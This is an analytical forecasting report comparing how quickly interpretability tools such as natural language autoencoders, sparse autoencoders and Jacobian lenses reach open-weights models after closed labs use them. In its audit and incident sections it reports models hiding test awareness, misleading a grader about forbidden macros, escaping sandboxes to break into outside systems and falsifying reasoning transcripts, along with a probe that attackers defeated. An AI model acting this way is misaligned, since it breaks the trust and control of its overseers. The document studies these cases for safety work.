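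Their best reply is to edit an explanation and see if the model's behaviour changes to match. When Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, the NLA text suggested that it had already chosen "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the text to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the AR and steered the model along the difference. It switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time, but that might only be because talking about mice makes the word more likely. In another test, the user asked for an odd number but the system prompt rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA text and steered along that difference, odd numbers became much more common. The edit didn't add a request for odd numbers, so this is better evidence that the text had captured something the model was using. However, the behaviour is fragile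 and didn't seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

### NLAs in the audits of Claude

Anthropic used NLAs while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, the user mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian. The NLA explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five such transcripts, the explanations named the eventual language long before the model used it. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples.

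Opus 4.6 also sometimes disregarded the results its tools returned. The auditors gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged the calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. An attribution graph supported this, showing that the earlier answer influenced the output more than the calculator's did. Some explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

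The audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, included a task that forbade macros. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. Its written output didn't explain this line, but the NLA explanations described it as a way to mislead a grader.

In both the language and calculator cases, researchers got a hypothesis from the NLA and confirmed it with another method. To do the same, open groups would need the second method as well as a trained NLA. For the language problem, that method was a search of the training data.

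Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports audit results in which Opus 4.6 recognised some tests without saying so. The researchers flagged a transcript if an explanation at any of 50 random tokens in the model's responses showed awareness of a test. They flagged 16 per cent of transcripts from tests of destructive actions while coding, although the model never voiced suspicion in those tests. The figure was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, and under 1 per cent in real conversations.

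The comparison with real conversations is essential because a flag on any one of 50 tokens flags the whole transcript, so false alarms add up. If one explanation in a thousand were wrong, independently of the others, about 5 per cent of transcripts would be flagged. The measure exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. It rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from test awareness, and it tended to fall when they made test prompts more realistic.

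The NLA measure also misses some cases where the model suspects a test. In a blackmail scenario, it detected this suspicion less often than the model openly stated it, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the percentages only to compare one test with another. They also accept that linear probes might detect the same awareness. If so, outsiders could match this part of the standard without an NLA.

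### The auditing game

The 12 to 15 per cent figure comes from a model organism that Anthropic had used before, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training texts included documents about a made-up Oxford study. The study listed 52 flaws supposedly shared by all reward models, the models that score a chatbot's answers during training. Further training taught the model organism to exploit 47 of these flaws and conceal its reason for doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because the study claimed that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

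The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could question the organism and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. To win, it had to find out that the organism knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models; spotting the chocolate was not enough. Winning agents typically provoked one of the odd behaviours, read the NLA explanations and found a phrase such as "known reward model biases".

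SAEs didn't reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea behind it. In earlier work at Anthropic, auditors with an SAE had succeeded only if the SAE's training data included the documents about the study. The NLA succeeded without them in its training data, which is more impressive. But the NLA started as a copy of the organism, which had been trained on the documents. So outsiders who download an NLA made for the original version of an open model might not get the same benefit on a modified version. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs transfer well between versions of a model but say that they did not study this carefully.

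Even in the best result without training data, the auditor succeeded at most 15 per cent of the time. The result-parity question allows open auditors to fall 10 percentage points short of the lab's rate, which is too lenient when that rate is so low. If the lab's rate were 15 per cent, they could pass with 5 per cent, barely above what Anthropic's auditors achieved without NLAs. For rates this low, it would be better to require two-thirds of the lab's rate, which here would be 10 per cent.

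The rule of counting the highest published rate also creates a problem, because that rate might measure how well the auditor can search training data rather than how much the NLA helps. When the auditor could search only the organism's first-stage training data, it found the fictional study almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. A forecaster should therefore specify the condition without training data. One hidden motive is also a weak basis for a standard when the question asks for ten planted behaviours.

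### What is known about OpenAI

OpenAI has an interpretability team, which built the 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4. There is much less evidence that OpenAI uses such tools to investigate its current models.

The best opportunity came in July 2026, when AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Henry, they relied on the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning, although the agents had looked for ways to falsify them. METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report and found no mention of activations or interpretability.

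The reports don't rule out that OpenAI can read its models' activations. They cover one incident, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could no longer query the main model involved. They do show that owning the weights is not enough to read a model's activations afterwards if nobody keeps the model available or records the activations at the time. OpenAI said its remedy was a system that monitors written reasoning. By its account, this system was not running during the incident, and would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been.

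The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* describes later talks between OpenAI and Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. The talks could mean that OpenAI's own tools are weak, or that it values interpretability enough to want more of it. Either way, the documented standard for closed labs comes largely from Anthropic, so a forecast that assumes all closed labs have equally good tools goes beyond the evidence.

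### A change of aims

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned from trying to explain how a whole network works, for years the field's most ambitious goal, to practical safety problems. Nanda and colleagues had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, judging them by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations. They write that, in hindsight, they learned little from these scores about whether SAEs were useful. For example, they had expected classifiers built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be largely false. They now recommend choosing a concrete task that resembles the real goal and checking whether a method helps with it.

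Their main example was the steering of Sonnet 4.5. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed out that simple steering had worked better in that case than complex methods. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, said that the most ambitious version of the field Nanda once dreamed of is "probably dead".

Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team's priorities had shifted substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now focuses on detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. Lindsey attributes the shift to recent developments. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier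 Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Claude and other systems have also attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

One critic, commenting on the DeepMind post, argued that nobody could have planned the work of Newton or Darwin around its expected benefits, and that the same may be true of understanding neural networks. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that practical scores favour whatever beats a simple black-box method, even if it explains nothing. These critics may be right about the science, but the forecast depends on what labs do.

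Labs no longer make a complete map of a frontier model their main goal, so open groups don't have to reproduce one to reach parity. But monitoring and forensic work depend on conversations, logs and training records that outsiders rarely have. Labs may also be more reluctant to publish monitors than tools for studying a model's internals. Henry cites an experiment that drove a probe's detection rate to zero, though only when the attackers had access to the probe or control over the model's training. Publishing a working monitor gives attackers part of that access. This worry is plausible, but no lab has given it as a reason for withholding a tool.

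The tools also keep changing. By October 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) had described improvements to the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts that a model represents at its middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a result changes when each number in the input changes, and the original lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts. Some positions are so noisy that they spoil the average. The improved version, the J++ lens, sorts activations into clusters, fits a table to each cluster, and learns how much weight to give each one, which mostly means discarding the bad clusters. The result is still one linear map per layer, far simpler than an NLA. Anthropic also published a new SAE variant in June. An open group that matched the NLAs of May 2026 would therefore match only one part of what Anthropic had by the end of the year.

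### What a tool release leaves out

Anthropic released NLA training code and trained NLAs for several open models along with the paper. The J++ lens also came with code and trained lenses. Even with all of this, an outsider would still struggle to repeat much of the audit work.

| Anthropic's work | What it needed besides tools | Who has this for an open-weights model |
|---|---|---|
| Steering Sonnet 4.5 | Contrasting sentences | Anyone |
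| Explaining the foreign-language answers | Training data and early versions of the model | The developer, unless it publishes them |
| Finding the forbidden macro | Transcripts from training | The developer |
| Comparing tests with real use | Users' conversations | Companies that run the model, and users who share theirs |
| Investigating break-ins | Full logs of the incident | Whoever ran the model at the time |

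The developer of an open-weights model could do nearly everything in this table for its own model. A Chinese company that releases a frontier-sized model has the training data and the intermediate versions (called checkpoints), even if it never publishes them. Some open developers publish both, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo models. This makes the OLMo models unusually good for forensic work, but they are far less capable than frontier models. The disadvantage is greatest for independent researchers studying the strongest open-weights models.

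Incident records may matter more as the labs turn to forensic work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, and another in testing by the UK AI Security Institute. In October Anthropic published another report on unintended actions during evaluations and internal use. Outsiders can read these accounts, but they can't run new tools on the original activations. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, quoted by Henry, complained in November that the evidence needed to forecast the next few months is "closely held proprietary information" inside the developers.

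Experience with a particular model is harder to put in a table. In the auditing game, the output of an NLA two-thirds of the way through the organism included some of the individual flaws but didn't mention reward models. An NLA just before the midpoint succeeded. The team chose that depth because earlier work at Anthropic had found the relevant feature there. An outside group with an equally good NLA could easily have chosen the later layer, found no mention of reward models and concluded that the method didn't work.

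### How long Anthropic used NLAs before publishing them

The lag between internal use and publication was at least three months for NLAs. Anthropic used them to audit Opus 4.6 before releasing it on 5 February 2026, and published the NLA paper on 7 May, 91 days after the release. The audit must have begun some time before the release, so the actual lag was longer.

The release date of Claude Opus 4.5 suggests a rough upper limit on how long Anthropic had NLAs before publishing the paper. The warm start used summaries from Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, 164 days before the paper. The time could be longer if staff had Opus 4.5 before the public did, or trained earlier NLAs on another model's summaries. Three to six months is a reasonable range, and the best single guess is about four.

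The idea was already public. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design in 2023, and Kit Fraser-Taliente invented Anthropic's version while in its fellows programme. A researcher named Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time, also using a warm start and a reward for reconstruction. Anthropic was the first to have a version that worked on a frontier model and evidence that it helped in audits.

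For NLAs, the internal-use lag accounted for nearly all of Anthropic's lead over the smaller open models, because the code and trained tools were released with the paper. Steering against test awareness had a shorter lag, probably weeks, since Anthropic described it in the system card of the model it was testing. Two cases are too few for a reliable average, and these are biased towards short lags because a lag can be measured only once a lab publishes the method. A tool that a lab has used privately for two years and still not published is missing from the data.

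## Dating how each method reached open models

Anthropic had NLAs for three to six months before it published them, but outsiders got the code and several trained NLAs along with the paper. Other methods took longer to reach open models, and most of them reached only small ones. The lag before a new kind of tool is available for at least one open-weights model is usually a matter of months, but the largest open-weights models mostly lack such tools.

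### From a lab's paper to an open version

In this table of method lags, "base" means the raw model and "chat" means a version that its developer trained for conversation.

| Method | Closed lab's publication | Open version | Model and layers | Maker | Method lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | October 2023 | September 2023 | Small Pythia models, base | Outside researchers | 0 |
| Large SAEs | 21 May 2024 | 10 January 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B, chat, layer 50 | Goodfire | 234 days |
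| Large SAEs, on a far bigger model | 21 May 2024 | About April 2025 | DeepSeek R1 (671B), chat | Goodfire | About 11 months |
| Attribution graphs | 27 March 2025 | 29 May 2025 | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, base, every layer | Anthropic Fellows and Decode Research | 63 days |
| Activation oracles | None | December 2025 | Open chat models | Mostly outside researchers | Does not apply |
| NLAs | 7 May 2026 | 7 May 2026 | Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and 12B, Qwen2.5 7B, one layer each | Anthropic | 0 |
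| Jacobian lens | 6 July 2026 | 6 July 2026 | 36 models by 10 July, up to 70B | Anthropic and Neuronpedia | 0 |

SAEs had no lag. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, who were outside the frontier labs, posted their paper a few weeks before Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*. Anthropic applied the method to a toy model with one layer and 512 neurons rather than to Claude, as Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* notes.

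The labs pulled ahead in May 2024, when Anthropic published work on SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. OpenAI followed in June with an SAE for GPT-4, but the trained SAEs it released were for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model.

How long outsiders took to match the Claude SAEs depends on what counts as a match. Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope 71 days later, but its full coverage stopped at a 9-billion-parameter model. Goodfire published an SAE for a 70-billion-parameter model after 234 days. By number of features, outsiders still haven't matched the Claude SAEs after 30 months. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) lists 34 million features for the widest Claude SAE, 16 million for GPT-4's and about a million for Gemma Scope's. The widest SAEs in Alibaba's 2026 release have 128,000.

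Width is a poor measure of usefulness, though, and comparing widths also favors the labs because it ignores how many layers were covered. The Claude and GPT-4 SAEs each covered a single layer, while Gemma Scope and Llama Scope covered every layer of their models. Outsiders were better equipped to follow a computation through a model, but their models were much weaker.

Attribution graphs reached open models two months after Anthropic's paper on them. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a code library, circuit-tracer, and a website for drawing graphs on two very small models. The graphs for one of these, Gemma, used single-layer transcoders that Google DeepMind had already published with Gemma Scope. Anthropic's paper had used cross-layer transcoders, and *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced these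 for both models on 6 August, 132 days after that paper.

By January 2026, circuit-tracer could handle any model in Hugging Face's standard Transformers library if the user wrote a short mapping (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*). In April, a team from Fudan University extended the graphs to attention, which the original method holds fixed, in a version that runs on Qwen3-1.7B (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). So within about a year the code could draw graphs for almost any model that had transcoders, though most of those models were small.

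An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them. The approach goes back to LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues published in 2024, so it doesn't fit the pattern of a closed lab publishing a method and outsiders copying it. That leaves no closed lab's publication to measure from. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested an oracle on a model trained to play Taboo, in which the model has to lead the user to a secret word without saying it. The oracle named both the game and the word, "tree".

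If anything, the idea went the other way. Anthropic's NLA paper builds on this work, and its first three authors (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and Ong) are also co-authors of Karvonen's. The two tools aren't interchangeable, because an oracle has no second model to check its answers against the activation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that. It could then look accurate in a test while revealing nothing that the text didn't.

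The two newest methods came with open versions. The Hugging Face user kitft posted NLA pairs for four open models on 6 and 7 May 2026 (*NLA Models*), and Anthropic provided a library for training more. Anthropic released code for the Jacobian lens with the paper, and Neuronpedia had lenses for 36 models by the end of the launch week.

If we leave out activation oracles and use Llama 3.3 70B as the match for large SAEs, the five lags are 0, 0, 0, 63 and 234 days, with a median of 0. None of these cases is unfinished, so the Kaplan–Meier correction changes nothing. Even if large SAEs counted as unfinished because nobody has matched their width, the median would still be 0.

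### Most of the fast copies came from the labs

Outsiders mostly didn't have to copy these methods themselves, because Anthropic or people in its fellows programme made or helped to make the open versions of attribution graphs, NLAs and the Jacobian lens. Other groups contributed to circuit tracing, but Lin credits Anthropic with spending significant time helping them implement it properly. The short lags of 2025 and 2026 are therefore mainly evidence about Anthropic's publication policy, and the median of zero doesn't show that outsiders can copy these methods instantly.

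Large SAEs are the best guide to what happens without that help. Anthropic and OpenAI described how they trained theirs but released neither the dictionaries nor the models. A company with money and specialist staff took almost eight months to publish an SAE for a 70-billion-parameter model. If a lab publishes a costly method in 2027 without code, eight months is a more sensible first guess for the delay than zero. But one case can't support a precise estimate, and coding agents have improved greatly since 2024.

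Methods that need few resources spread quickly, with or without help from the lab that developed them. Lin and colleagues mention a draft replication of Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts* paper that covered six open models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, within weeks of the original. In June 2025 OpenAI reported finding features for a "misaligned persona" in one of its models. Arditi and Chen looked for similar features in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and Neuronpedia was hosting their SAEs by November.

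The method-parity question is stricter than the table in that it counts a tool only if the lab has used it on a closed model, and looser in that it accepts any open model with at least 1 billion parameters. Under those rules, the lag for SAEs runs from Claude 3 Sonnet to Gemma Scope, which is at most 71 days. The lag was 63 days for attribution graphs and zero for NLAs and the Jacobian lens, so all four methods met the six-month deadline. Both lags over six months in the table result from requiring a large open model.

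Four out of four is a good record, but the list may be biased. Methods become famous partly because people can try them, so it is easy to leave out a tool that nobody outside a lab ever reproduced. The resolver's running list in the method-parity question avoids this problem.

### From a model's release to its first tools

In the next table, the coverage lag ends when the first SAE or set of transcoders for the model was published. A plus sign marks a model that still had neither on 28 November 2026. The other lags are upper limits, since somebody may have uploaded an obscure SAE earlier.

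| Model | Weights released | Tools published | Maker | Layers and version | Coverage lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 27 June 2024 | 31 July 2024 | Google DeepMind | Every layer, base | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 July 2024 | 27 October 2024 | Fudan University | All 32 layers, base | 96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 December 2024 | 10 January 2025 | Goodfire | Layer 50, chat | 35 |
| DeepSeek R1 (671B) | 20 January 2025 | About April 2025 | Goodfire | Two SAEs, chat | About 85 |
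| Gemma 3 27B | 12 March 2025 | 19 December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Every layer, base and chat | 282 |
| Qwen3 4B | 28 April 2025 | By 6 August 2025 | Anthropic Fellows | Every layer, chat | At most 100 |
| Kimi K2 (1T) | 11 July 2025 | None | | | 505+ |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 August 2025 | 8 August 2025 | Goodfire | Layer 15, chat | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 August 2025 | None | | | 480+ |
| Qwen3.5 27B | February 2026 | 30 April 2026 | Alibaba | All 64 layers, chat | About 65 |
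| Kimi K3 (2.8T) | 27 July 2026 | None | | | 124+ |
| GLM-5.3 | About September 2026 | None | | | About 85+ |

Two of the dates are estimates. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, which announced the R1 SAEs, cites Anthropic's circuit-tracing work of 27 March 2025, so the lag for R1 was at least 66 days. For GLM-5.3, SemiAnalysis reported in August 2026 that Z.ai had promised the weights within two weeks, and the cloud company Vultr was serving the model by September.

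Google DeepMind has provided the most complete sets of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Lieberum and colleagues published Gemma Scope on the same day that Google released Gemma 2 2B, so that model had no coverage lag. Only a developer can train tools on a model before its release. The 9-billion-parameter version had come out a month earlier, and the 27-billion-parameter version got SAEs for only a few layers.

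The next set, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), was bigger. It covered every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with both SAEs and transcoders. It also covered the chat versions, which Gemma Scope had mostly skipped. But it took much longer to arrive, coming out more than nine months after the main Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced its turn towards practical safety problems 18 days earlier, so a third set on this scale may never come. Gemma 4 has no equivalent in Neuronpedia's catalogue. Its SAEs, by the researcher David Chanin, cover one middle layer in each of three sizes (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*).

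*Qwen-Scope* (2026) presents SAEs for every layer of seven models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. All are base models except Qwen3.5 27B. AI Beat (2026) dates the release to 30 April 2026, when the Qwen3 models were a year old and Qwen3.5 27B was about two months old. Alibaba published the SAEs for both generations together, so the shorter lag for Qwen3.5 only reflects its later release and isn't evidence that Alibaba is getting faster. The Qwen3 row in the table uses a different model, Qwen3 4B, for which Anthropic Fellows had trained transcoders the previous summer.

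Llama Scope (He et al.) is the best example of full coverage by people with no connection to the model's developer. It trained 256 SAEs and transcoders on Llama 3.1 8B, covering four positions in each of the model's 32 layers at two dictionary sizes, and used public text rather than Meta's own training data. The work took at most 96 days, which is quick for a university team.

All these makers left out the big models. Llama 3.1 also came in 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions, and Qwen3 in a 235-billion-parameter version. Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope don't cover the largest model in either family, and Neuronpedia doesn't list those models.

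### What the waiting models do to the median

The eight finished coverage lags run from 3 to 282 days, with a median of 75. That median is too optimistic because it leaves out the four models without tools. With the Kaplan–Meier method, which accounts for them, the median rises to 96 days, and about 61 per cent of models have their first tool within six months.

Having one tool is a low bar, because an SAE for a single layer can't produce an attribution graph. The results look very different if coverage means SAEs or transcoders for every layer:

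| Standard | Models up to 70B | Models above 100B | Median lag | Covered within six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one SAE or transcoder set | 7 of 7 | 1 of 5 | 96 days | 61% |
| SAEs or transcoders for every layer | 5 of 7 | 0 of 5 | Not reached | 35% |

"Not reached" means the estimated share of models still waiting never falls to half. Llama 3.3 70B, R1 and gpt-oss-20b count as still waiting, although they have had SAEs for some layers since 2025. Neuronpedia's *gpt-oss-20b* page also lists a September 2025 set by Andy Arditi that covers several layers.

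Of the five models above 100 billion parameters, only R1 has a published SAE, while all seven smaller models have at least one. With only 12 models, the percentages could easily be off by 15 points or more, but chance is unlikely to produce such a clear split by size.

The choice of models also makes coverage look better than it is. The table includes nearly every model that has a well-known set of tools, because people remember those sets, but omits several large models that never got one. Adding Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3's 235-billion-parameter version would lower both percentages.

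### The SAE that Goodfire built and did not publish

Kimi K2 would be covered if private tools counted. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released the trillion-parameter model in base and chat versions in July 2025 (AIwire, *China’s Moonshot AI Releases Trillion Parameter Model Kimi K2*, 2025). A reasoning version, Kimi K2 Thinking, followed in November. On 25 February 2026, Goodfire described recording activations from one layer of K2 Thinking, training an SAE on them, and using its features to steer the model's reasoning as the model wrote it.

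Goodfire's post describes the engineering in detail but doesn't offer the K2 Thinking SAE for download. The SAE also can't have been among the six public models on Goodfire's Hugging Face page in June 2026. The newest update to any of them was in August 2025, to the one for gpt-oss-20b, three months before K2 Thinking existed.

A year earlier, Goodfire had published two SAEs for R1, one of the datasets behind them, and databases of example texts for each feature, because few researchers could run the model themselves. Its *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* had done much the same for two smaller models. Goodfire hasn't said why it kept the K2 SAE private. It might see commercial value in the SAE, or think that a first attempt isn't worth releasing.

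Either way, the case affects how to interpret the long wait for K2. Someone outside the closed frontier labs could read a trillion-parameter model's activations within four months of its release, but the public still had nothing nine months after that. A forecast of when outsiders can build tools would be much too early as a forecast of when they will publish them, so the two need separate estimates.

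Counting private tools would raise the share of large models covered from one in five to two in five. The share might be higher still, since Moonshot, Z.ai and other companies could have tools they have never mentioned.

### The newest large models

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are the best candidates for the strongest open-weights model of late 2026, and neither appears to have a public SAE, transcoder or NLA. Neuronpedia lists no model from either family. Web searches for tools for Kimi K3 and for GLM-5, the first model in the GLM-5 series, found nothing. An unadvertised upload could exist, but it would be of little use if nobody can find it.

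GLM-5 makes it harder to attribute the gap to how new these models are. According to SemiAnalysis, Z.ai released the 744-billion-parameter model on 11 February 2026, so researchers have had more than nine months to build tools for it. Early work on GLM-5 might also have been useful for later versions. Vultr says GLM-5.3 improves on GLM-5.2 through post-training, meaning further training of a finished base model, and SAEs often still work after that kind of change.

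Even good interpretability tools for Kimi K3 would need to be checked again on its successor, K3.1 Pro. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* gives 4 November 2026 as the release date for K3.1 Pro's weights, only 100 days after K3's. Moonshot replaced the attention mechanism in 24 of the model's 93 layers. A dictionary trained on K3 might still work on K3.1 Pro, but nobody has tested this. Kimi may change faster than outsiders can train tools for it.

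One encouraging exception is DeepSeek's V4-Flash, a model with about 280 billion parameters released in April 2026. Someone had uploaded Jacobian lenses for it by 7 August, a month after Anthropic published the method. According to the uploader's page, *DeepSeek-V4-Flash — early-lens & J-lens artifacts*, fitting them took only 25 prompts. At the end of August, Lin (2026) demonstrated the lens on V4-Flash in *Introducing*, using interp-engine, Neuronpedia's new software for recording and changing activations in large models.

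V4-Flash therefore got a tool from a closed lab when it was about four months old, even though it is far bigger than most models in Neuronpedia's catalogue. This was feasible because fitting the lens takes so little compute. Neuronpedia lists no SAE release for V4-Flash, so the model wouldn't meet the criteria of the coverage-parity question or even count as covered in the table above. Its case suggests that large models will get simple tools long before they get dictionaries such as SAEs.

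### When a published tool is also easy to reach

Some researchers can download an SAE but can't run its model. They have to wait until Neuronpedia hosts the SAE, which can be much later. Goodfire published its Llama 3.3 70B SAE in January 2025, but Neuronpedia didn't add it until November, 306 days later. Llama 3.3 70B was then the largest model on the site, according to Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*.

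More recent delays are shorter. Pages for some Gemma Scope 2 models were still incomplete 40 days after Google DeepMind's announcement. Neuronpedia had part of Qwen-Scope online within 17 days, but only one layer from each of three models. NLAs and Jacobian lenses were on Neuronpedia from the start because Anthropic had worked with it beforehand. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* also lists attention heads from 37 models and individual neurons from 10.

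The hosting delay affects how many people can look for problems in a model. This matters most for large models, which hardly any independent researcher can afford to run. The delay doesn't affect the coverage-parity question, because anything that people can download counts.

### Are the open models small, old or both?

The evidence for "small" is strong. Every open version of a closed lab's method first appeared on models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, and attribution graphs first appeared on models with 1 and 2 billion. Volunteers have since trained NLAs for even smaller models. One of them made an NLA for Gemma 4 E2B on a consumer GPU with 4 gigabytes of memory.

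Some interpretability tools were released for open models that were already many months old, but SAEs have reached new models faster. When Anthropic released its NLAs, Gemma 3 27B was 14 months old, Llama 3.3 70B was 17 months old and Qwen2.5 7B was nearly 20. The models used for the first public attribution graphs were 8 and 10 months old. Goodfire published an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B when the model was five weeks old, and one for gpt-oss-20b within three days of that model's release.

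The difference probably arises because complicated methods need earlier tools and a known model to compare against. Anthropic's fellows could draw graphs for Gemma 2 2B without training anything because Gemma Scope already included the transcoders. Llama 3.3 70B has also accumulated tools, with an SAE in January 2025, an "assistant axis" for monitoring its persona in January 2026, an NLA in May and a Jacobian lens in July. Each tool makes the model more convenient for the next group, so researchers keep adding tools to a few well-studied models for years after developers have moved on to better models.

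This habit helps research but hurts coverage parity, which requires all the tools on one new model within six months. Gemma 3 27B probably comes closest to having the full set. Google DeepMind supplied the SAEs and transcoders 282 days after the model's release, Neuronpedia could draw Gemma 3 graphs after at most 322 days, and Anthropic's NLA arrived after 421. The last delay shouldn't count in full, because nobody outside Anthropic knew how to train such an NLA before May 2026. Even without the NLA, Gemma 3 27B took over ten months to get the other tools, and it was never the strongest open-weights model.

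No model that was among the strongest at its release has met the six-month standard. Six months after release, R1 had two SAEs, and Kimi K2 and GLM-5 had nothing public. Kimi K3 reaches six months on 26 January 2027.

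## Choosing base rates from earlier machine-learning techniques

There is only one clear case of outsiders copying an expensive interpretability method without the lab's help. Goodfire took almost eight months to publish a large SAE, and one case isn't enough to tell whether that is typical. Other machine-learning techniques provide more cases. Outsiders have matched language models, image generators and protein predictors that closed labs announced first, and most of the dates are public.

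A reference class is a set of past cases, and a base rate is the median or success rate forecasters take from it. The choice of class can determine the forecast, since the lags in the cases below range from zero to nearly two years. A useful class has the same obstacles to copying as the target, and its lags start and end with the same kinds of event.

### GPT-3 and its four lags

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020 and kept the weights private. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier traced how the ability to build such models spread to other developers. His two main figures are 7 months and 23 months, but his evidence supports at least four answers:

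| What counts as catching up | Model | Months after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Another developer has trained a better model | DeepMind's Gopher, December 2020 | 7 |
| Researchers can apply for the weights of an equally good model | Meta's OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 |
| Anyone can download a similar model | BigScience's BLOOM, July 2022 | 25 |
| Anyone can download a clearly better model | None by 15 November 2022 | More than 29 |

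The parity questions cover only tools that anyone can download, so 25 months is the closest match. The seven-month figure describes what a rival lab could do in private. DeepMind didn't publish Gopher until December 2021, and Cottier estimates that it held the paper back nine months longer than necessary.

Compute was the main obstacle to replicating GPT-3. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including trial runs, and that Meta spent $6 million on OPT-175B. Part of the difference came from better chips and from training software that other groups had released in the meantime. Expertise was the next biggest obstacle, though money could partly replace it. With about $10 million for computing, a developer could afford some failed runs and needed only about four people with two years of relevant experience between them. With about $2 million, only the top three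 to seven labs had the skill and hardware to succeed.

Ideas and data were much less of a problem, because most of the ideas became public and the data cost far less than the computing. DeepMind and Google already had the chips and the engineers. Cottier thinks they were slower than OpenAI because they hadn't realised how useful such a model would be, or how predictably language models improve with size. Publicity about GPT-3 therefore did the most to speed up copying, followed by donated computing and open training software.

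So for most of those 25 months, outsiders knew roughly what to do but couldn't afford it. Anyone who wants transcoders for Kimi K3 today is in a similar position, although the costs are different.

### How far open models trail in general ability

Forecasters often quote the gap between the best open and closed models because several groups keep measuring it. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months). In May 2026, it reported an average lag of four months for the year so far.

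That increase is weak evidence that the gap is growing, because the method also changed. The 2025 figure compares the dates on which closed and open models reached the same score. The 2026 figure is an average over every day from 1 January to 28 May, so it includes the weeks when the best open model was getting older without being replaced. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), for example, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, although its score had not changed.

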